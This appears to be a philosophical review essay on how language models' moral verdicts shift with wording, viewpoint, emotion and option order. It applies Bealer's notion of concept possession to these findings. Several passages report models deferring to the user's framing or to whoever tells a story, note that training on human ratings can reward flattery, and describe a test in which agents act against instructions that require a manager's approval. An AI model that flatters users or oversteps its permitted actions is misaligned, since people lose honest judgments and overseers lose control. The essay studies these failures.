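Some experiments change the question. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked models "Should I pull the lever?" and reported in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* that a reasoning model favored sacrificing one person more often than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and also asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the share of "yes" answers in Switch and Push.

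| Model | Switch, "Should I?" | Switch, "permissible?" | Push, "Should I?" | Push, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 97% | 5% | 9% |

GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever in 14% of its answers, said "no" about as often, and refused or said nothing definite in 69%. When Himmelreich described the case in full instead of just naming it, but still asked "Should I?", GPT-4o said "yes" every time. So the refusals depended on the rest of the prompt too, not only on the word "should".

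Himmelreich calls the different prompts semantically equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o mini therefore doesn't contradict itself when it answers that pushing is permissible but that the user should not push, though the 85-point gap is surprisingly large. The gap may also have a simpler explanation, because in Switch this model answered "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Its answers may therefore be weak evidence of which acts it classifies as permissible.

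### Added context and emotion

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed details of scenarios that might matter morally. Each of their 302 basic scenarios offers a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. They rewrote these to spell out the good that breaking the rule would do, to describe the victims' suffering vividly, or to replace strangers with the user's family or friends. They tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off. To reduce the influence of format, they averaged over three ways of asking the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions of each.

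Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on the models. But in a survey of 132 people, putting a family member or friend in danger had the largest effect, moving answers by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits.

The comparison between those rankings is rough, since people answered only 20 scenarios and the models' averages cover the full set. Each person also saw just one version of a scenario, so the survey can't show how many individuals would have changed their verdicts. On the 20 shared scenarios, models that agreed with people about the basic version did not necessarily shift as people did when the scenario changed. Neither group's shifts are clearly errors. Many people think we owe more to our own children than to strangers,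 and a model's verdicts may be sound if they take this into account.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to the narrator's account of an act. For example, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by an average of 0.12 points with positive emotions and fell by 0.24 with negative ones.

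They also used sets of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. They gave all four claims the same emotion. The table shows how often the unreasonable pair then got a higher average rating than the reasonable pair.

| Model | With a positive emotion | With a negative emotion |
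|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

The often-quoted figure of 20% is a small model's worst result. It measures how often the ranking of a pair reversed, not how often a verdict changed from right to wrong. More capable models generally did better. The percentages also include any reversals that would have occurred if the models had simply rated the claims again.

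Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share these shifts, but their evidence is thin. Four people rated 100 of the everyday situations, and none rated the sets of four claims. They judged the same texts as the models, but each saw all three versions of a situation, which might have encouraged consistent ratings. On average, both kinds of emotion raised their ratings slightly. But one person rated acts 0.85 points higher when the narrator had a negative emotion, a larger shift than most of the models showed in either direction. Feelings can also be relevant to how we judge someone. Remorse, for instance, raised the models' ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator recognizes they did wrong.

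### Whether the verdicts form a ranking

If a model judges lying worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge lying worse than disrespect. This property is called transitivity. Without it, no ranking from worst to least bad can fit the verdicts. Wasson and colleagues tested it with short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. The model had to say which wrong was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, each in two orders, so each model had 12 chances to produce a consistent ranking.

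The models tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. In 36 of the 60 resulting sets, the model's preferences in every pair fit a single ranking. Only eight sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to favor the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, passing the first test in ten of its 12 sets and the stricter test in six.

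If a model chose at random in all 21 pairs, the probability that its choices would fit some ranking is 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%, so a pass rate of 60% indicates a good deal of order. But the order often depended on how the pairs were presented. Swapping the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care went from first place to second-last. Sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers read the probabilities directly.

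The count of 26 out of 30 does not mean that the models reversed most of their choices, because one changed pair is enough to alter a ranking. If swapping the descriptions had an independent 5% chance of changing the favored option in each of a set's 21 pairs, about two-thirds of the sets would still contain at least one change (1 − 0.95²¹).

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced a transitive ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Researchers who report only averages could therefore credit a model with a stable moral ranking that it never followed. Earlier research found that people's moral choices are transitive under suitable statistical models, and that most people also put physical care first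 and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues tested no people, so the comparison is indirect.

### Training a model to give steadier verdicts

Developers can train a model to be more consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve the moral judgment of Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model argue about each from the standpoint of five ethical theories. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared them in pairs, in both orders, to decide which was better argued. Training made answers like the winning ones more likely.

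They then tested the model on new material. One test swapped the order of two options in difficult dilemmas. Another used posts in which people asked for advice, to see whether the model accepted the assumptions built into the user's question and whether it still sided with the narrator when the other party told the story. In a third, the model had to choose the right moral for a fable. The last column of the table shows results for the untrained model with four well-chosen examples in its prompt.

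| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are swapped | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the flips, but it did not make the model better at questioning what users told it and made it slightly worse at interpreting fables. The model rated its own answers for whether they accepted the user's framing, which is a weak check, but a larger model's ratings of the same answers also showed an increase in acceptance. Some of the fall in flips may also come from reduced randomness, because the researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. A model that put more probability on one verdict would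 flip less often even if the order of the options had never mattered.

The gain in consistency also did not extend to comparing arguments written by people. Swapping the order of these arguments changed the trained model's preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a firm verdict learns to accept the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. They have not tested this explanation, and they trained only one small model, running each version of the method once.

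## What unstable verdicts show about whether a model possesses moral concepts

If someone called an act wrong under one description and not wrong under another, we might doubt that she fully understood wrongness. We might have the same doubt about a language model whose verdict changes with the prompt. Philosophers who write about models usually discuss moral competence, the capacity to respond to the considerations that make acts right or wrong. Bealer's notion of determinate possession is different, and he developed it long before these models existed, so applying it to them extends his view.

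### From a changed verdict to nominal possession

The argument against the model runs:

1. A model calls an act wrong under one presentation of a case and not wrong under another, more often than random variation can explain.
2. The presentations do not differ in anything that bears on whether the act is wrong.
3. If a thinker fully understood wrongness, her verdicts would not depend on such differences.
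4. Therefore, the model does not fully understand wrongness, and has at best nominal possession of the concept.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, come closest to this argument. They hold that a morally competent system gives the same verdict when the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and responds when they change. They tested nine leading models as agents in three invented jobs. In one job, the agent discovers a leak at an industrial plant, and an engineer asks it to intervene, although its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran each combination 100 times. At a single level of severity, a model's rate of acting differed between paraphrases by up to 99 percentage points. No model was consistent across all three jobs.

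Libert and colleagues conclude that these agents lack something necessary for aligning them with human values. The researchers do not mention nominal possession. Premise 3 and the argument's conclusion come from applying Bealer's distinction to results like theirs.

Even nominal possession requires beliefs, desires or other attitudes that involve the concept. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, partly because models' outputs may be too unstable for goals to explain. If the outputs are that unstable, the flips in verdict might show that a model lacks the concept altogether. But Bealer allows that a creature can possess a concept nominally just because we customarily describe it that way, as we do small children and animals. Many people already say that a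 chatbot "thinks" something is wrong, so a model might possess the concept nominally on that ground, though this would reflect our habits of speech more than the model itself.

### The parity reply

Premise 3 has awkward consequences when applied to people. Trained philosophers judge Switch more harshly after reading Push, and the share who chose the gamble in the rescue problem rose by 47 percentage points when the options were worded in terms of deaths. A defender of models can therefore argue that if such shifts rule out full understanding, many moral philosophers lack it too, and if they don't, the model may have it.

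Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a common reply to the claim that models cannot reason. Models judge valid arguments less accurately when the conclusion is hard to believe, but so do people, and we do not conclude that people cannot reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. An example is excusing a person's grammatical slip but treating a model's as proof that it does not know the grammar. The reply is about reasoning, so extending it to the possession of moral concepts is a further step.

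Bealer can accept that philosophers do not fully understand wrongness, since he never says that anyone does. This leaves premise 3 intact, but the conclusion no longer sets models apart from ethics professors. Because he allows that possession may come in degrees, we could still ask how far each falls short of full possession.

The model's swing of 99 points and the philosophers' swing of 47 measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't by itself show that the model is much less stable. Each philosopher answered once, whereas 100 runs of a model are more like one person answering 100 times and forgetting each answer. At least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently under the other wording, and some of them might have done so every time they were asked.

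Under Huang's formula for the effect of wording, a small push can also produce a large shift in answers. When a dilemma is evenly balanced, the two wordings produce answers 99 points apart if the push *m* is about 5.3 times *s*, which measures how gradually the answers shift. If *s* is 0.019, a push of 0.1 is enough, on a scale from −1 to 1. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas with two defensible options, so some were probably close to balanced for some models. The 99-point shift was also the largest they found, not a typical one.

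### Where the comparison with people may fail

Some models tend to answer "no" whichever act that answer implies, but people given the same questions did not. We can understand why philosophers shift on Switch, since Push makes them think about the victim, but a model's preference for the word "no" is not a response to anything in the case. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk in cognitive science, suggests that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

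This difference can also count in a model's favor. If the model is biased toward "no" on every subject, that bias is little evidence about its grasp of wrongness in particular. A philosopher's order effect arises while she is thinking about killing and saving, so it may be better evidence of a defect in her moral understanding. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticize what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it solves problems differently from people. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea maintains that human thinking is a hybrid that current chatbots do not share, but says this view does not commit him to requiring the hybrid for possessing concepts.

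Output format raises a different problem, because researchers rarely give a person the same dilemma in several formats. Comparisons can also be uneven because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while a model gets only the question. We therefore do not know whether people would answer more consistently than models if given the same variety of prompts.

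The parity reply is harder to apply to training that rewards pleasing the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement. People flatter each other too, but a philosopher who flatters a friend usually has a different verdict that she keeps to herself, and a model may not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), in its summary of a roadmap for testing moral competence, explains that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. An actor who plays a saint one night and a murderer the next may also understand wrongness, but with an actor we can ask after the play what he himself thinks.

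### Applying a priori stability to a model

Bealer defines determinate possession by whether a verdict would settle as conditions and concepts improved, so one flip in ordinary conditions does not show that a model lacks it. A critic would have to show instead that the model could settle permanently on something false, or that it could never settle certain truths about which properties are identical. Bealer expects people's intuitions to shift somewhat. He holds only that experience has a severely limited ability to reverse a person's intuitions as her cognitive conditions improve, provided her understanding of the concepts stays the same.

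His demand that a thinker be able to settle questions applies to general claims, such as whether being a duty is the same as being the act with the best consequences. A thinker could waver forever over one hard dilemma and still meet it. An unstable or mistaken verdict might also come from a poor grasp of another concept in the case. For example, a model that misjudges a broken contract may misunderstand contracts rather than wrongness.

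Letting a model reason for longer is the most obvious way to improve its conditions. Millière and Rathkopf explain that a model can fail at a task and then succeed when it is free to write more intermediate steps. They also describe an experimental model that repeats its internal computation without writing anything. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. They regard the better answer as evidence of a competence the model already had. We can apply Bealer's definition here by treating extra computation as one of his higher levels.

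However, writing out more reasoning does not always improve a model's thinking. Millière and Buckner report that the logical validity of a model's written steps can be surprisingly weakly related to whether its final answer is correct. Bealer counts a level as higher only if it is better in every relevant respect, so longer reasoning would not qualify if it made the model lose track of the case.

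Researchers could also show the model both framings at once and ask whether they describe the same act. The model might then simply make its two answers match, so they should test it afterwards on a third wording. To teach the model a new concept, they could explain the distinction between killing as a means and killing as a side effect, without saying which acts are wrong under that distinction.

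Bealer's procedure also requires building a theory from the verdicts. In 2026, Daniel Drucker and Kyle Mahowald tested models on a similar task for 20 concepts. One copy of a model proposed counterexamples to a definition, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Expert judges considered many of the counterexamples invalid.

Suppose that, without reasoning first, a model answers "wrong" in 80% of runs under one wording and 30% under another. With long reasoning, the shares become 62% and 60%. The wording now makes little difference, but the model's verdict still varies from run to run. Shares of 96% and 95% that held with still more reasoning would be some evidence of stability, though no experiment can cover every possible improvement. So far the evidence is mixed. Huang found that more reasoning reduced some biases within the same model, but the reasoning models that judged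 the Reddit stories still changed about a fifth of their verdicts.

Testing a stronger model would not show whether the original one possesses a moral concept, because Bealer requires the thinker to understand the question in the same way throughout, and a model with different training may understand it differently. Similarly, a doctor's correct beliefs about arthritis do not show that her patient understood the concept all along. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared a small and a large version of Gemma-4 as judges of which of two arguments was better. When the order of the arguments changed, the small model tied or reversed its preference on 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the large one. On the pairs they decided, the two models agreed with human ratings about equally often (78.5% for the small model and 80.4% for the large one).

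It is less clear whether further training changes what a single model understands. Bealer thought surgery could cure the tribe who fell asleep at certain questions, and that it would leave their understanding unchanged. Training that only removed a preference for the last option might be like that surgery. Training that taught the model new moral verdicts would be more like educating the patient with arthritis. Developers who see only that the flip rate has fallen cannot tell which of these effects the training had.

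### What different kinds of sensitivity indicate

Random variation across identical prompts may mean that the model represents the case as balanced. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that several models' internal representations of moral dilemmas mostly encode the particular conflict rather than a settled judgment. A model could in principle represent the considerations on both sides accurately and still produce either verdict. But a thinker who found a case balanced should say so, instead of calling the act plainly wrong half the time and plainly permissible the other half. Variation is more worrying when the case is easy, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that flips were concentrated in the ambiguous stories, especially those in which the model had blamed nobody.

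A bias toward answers in a certain position, or toward "yes" or "no", suggests that something interferes between the model's verdict and the answer it gives. Millière and Rathkopf give a parallel from grammar. Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when the models have to say which sentence is better by answering 1 or 2. Choosing a number is an extra task that has nothing to do with grammar. Unstable moral verdicts can be explained the same way only if a steady preference appears once researchers remove the extra task. If the verdicts are just as unstable in every other format, there is no reason to believe that the bias hides any understanding.

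When a model defers to the speaker, its verdict depends on who is asking. Researchers can detect this by having each party to a quarrel tell the story in turn. The result may not show whether the model has a judgment that the deference overrides.

A change of viewpoint is the hardest to classify because it can carry real information. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, about 38% of the stories received the same verdict after surface edits but not after changes of viewpoint. They think models use the viewpoint as a cue to the social context. This is reasonable if a first-person account suggests something about the narrator, such as remorse, but a mistake if the model infers this from the word "I" alone.

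A gap in a model's understanding should also affect which facts it treats as relevant. *Language Model Moral Competence*, from the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, reports that several models did worse than people when the morally relevant facts were buried among irrelevant details. This is better evidence of a gap than a preference for "no", though poor attention could also explain it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing whether a model still picks out the same moral features after morally irrelevant changes.

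### One flip with three explanations

Suppose Paul has lost his job and made his friend Dana promise to tell nobody. His wife asks Dana directly whether something is wrong at Paul's work, and Dana tells her. When Dana tells the story in the first person and asks whether breaking the promise was wrong, a model outputs "not wrong" in 85 of 100 runs. When a narrator tells it in the third person, the model outputs "wrong" in 80 of 100. Random variation cannot explain a difference that large.

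The model may not fully understand when a promise of secrecy stops binding, so it has no settled answer and follows whatever cue is in the prompt. Or it may understand promises well enough but tend to excuse whoever is asking. It may also have reasonably interpreted the two stories differently. Dana's own account may suggest that she agonized over telling Paul's wife, while the narrator's account leaves open the possibility that she was gossiping. If so, the model has judged two slightly different acts, and both verdicts could be right.

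Three further tests could help to separate the explanations:

| Test | Gap in understanding | Bias toward the speaker | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul tells the story and asks | No clear prediction | "Wrong" much more often | Verdict depends on the motive his account suggests |
| Every version states Dana's motive | Flip may remain | Flip remains | Flip disappears |
| Neutral questions about similar promises | Answers conflict | Answers agree | Answers agree |

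If the model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, Bealer's definition requires researchers to give it more time and show it the conflicting answers before concluding that it lacks full understanding. If it then settled on a consistent view of promises that held up in new cases, the conflict would have come from poor conditions. In practice, more than one explanation may apply, because a model with an uncertain grasp of promises is more easily swayed by the person asking.

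### Steady and mistaken

Suppose one developer trains a model always to say that eating meat is wrong, and another developer trains one always to say that it is permissible. Neither model ever changes its verdict, but if they share a concept of wrongness, at least one is always mistaken.

A fixed habit can even pass most of the tests that Libert and colleagues propose. A model that never intervened at the plant, even with a manager's approval, would give the same verdict on every paraphrase, would not waver as the danger grew, and would never be close to an even split between verdicts. In the remaining test, it would fail only on the versions in which everyone concerned wants the agent to act and every authority permits it. Libert and colleagues accept this limit and describe their conditions as a minimum. Wasson and colleagues similarly say that a consistent ranking of wrongs is necessary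 but not sufficient for one kind of moral competence, because a process with no moral content could produce such a ranking.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that making a model's verdicts steadier can make it worse at easy cases. The well-chosen examples nearly eliminated their small model's order flips, but they also led it to call 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from five without the examples.

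On Bealer's account, a verdict that is false and would stay false through every improvement shows that the thinker lacks determinate possession. But we can use this test only where we already know the right answer. Where we don't, several philosophers recommend looking at a model's reasons. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, assess five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognizing when information is missing. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also want to replace accuracy of verdicts as the standard with criteria that include the quality of reasoning. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a philosopher's post published by the Cosmos Institute, argues that current models are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most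 people believe.

A model can also imitate good reasons, reproducing the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Their 2026 paper in *Nature* explains why existing tests do not prove moral competence, according to UAB, the university of co-author and philosopher Joshua May. Stability can help check the reasons a model gives. If a model's output gives Dana's promise as the deciding reason, removing the promise should change the verdict, and changing her name should not.

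### Whether a model has intuitions at all

Bealer defines an intuition as a conscious episode in which something seems to be so. If models are not conscious, they have no intuitions in this sense, and how often their verdicts change is irrelevant to his account. They would also not possess concepts determinately, however stable their verdicts were, because he defines determinate possession by what a thinker, or someone in the same epistemic situation, could settle using intuitions.

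Ernest Sosa once considered a less demanding view, on which a seeming is a kind of unprompted inclination to believe something. A model could more easily have that. Bealer objects that while he is writing, he is inclined to believe countless things about numbers, though none of them seems true to him at that moment. He adds that if someone altered a person's brain so that she was inclined to believe that gold has atomic number 79, she still would not intuit it, because nobody can know this by reflection alone. A critic could say the same about a model that calls lying wrong because human raters rewarded that answer. But parents also reward children for calling lying wrong, so coming from training cannot by itself disqualify an inclination.

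David Chalmers has proposed looking inside models for what he calls generalized propositional attitudes. As Millière and Buckner explain, these would resemble beliefs and desires but leave out features specific to human minds. We could extend the idea to intuitions by looking for an internal state that arises when a model processes a case, inclines it toward a verdict without step-by-step inference, and persists when someone tells the model that the verdict is false. Bealer's conditions of correctness and completeness concern what theory a thinker could reach from her intuitions and whether it would be true. We can apply the same conditions to these counterparts of intuitions without claiming that these states feel like anything. This adapts both philosophers' ideas, and Bealer would not call the result intuition.

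The argument from flips could apply to internal states that incline a model toward a verdict, if models have them. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers train a small program, called a probe, to read a feature from a model's internal activity, then alter that activity to see whether the output changes. Researchers could use the same method to look for a state that inclines the model toward "wrong". If the answer changed from "yes" to "no" while the state stayed the same, only the output would be unstable, but if the state changed too, so would the model's inclination. Finding such a state is unlikely to be easy, since probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

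Even a reliable counterpart might not give the model evidence. Bealer denies that never being wrong is enough to make a creature's guesses evidence for that creature, even if it is built to make them. A model's moral verdicts might likewise not be evidence for the model, but they could still be evidence for us, as a calculator's answers are, if we had grounds for thinking the model reliable. We can check a calculator by working out the sum, but to check a model on a hard moral case we would have to rely on our own intuitions.
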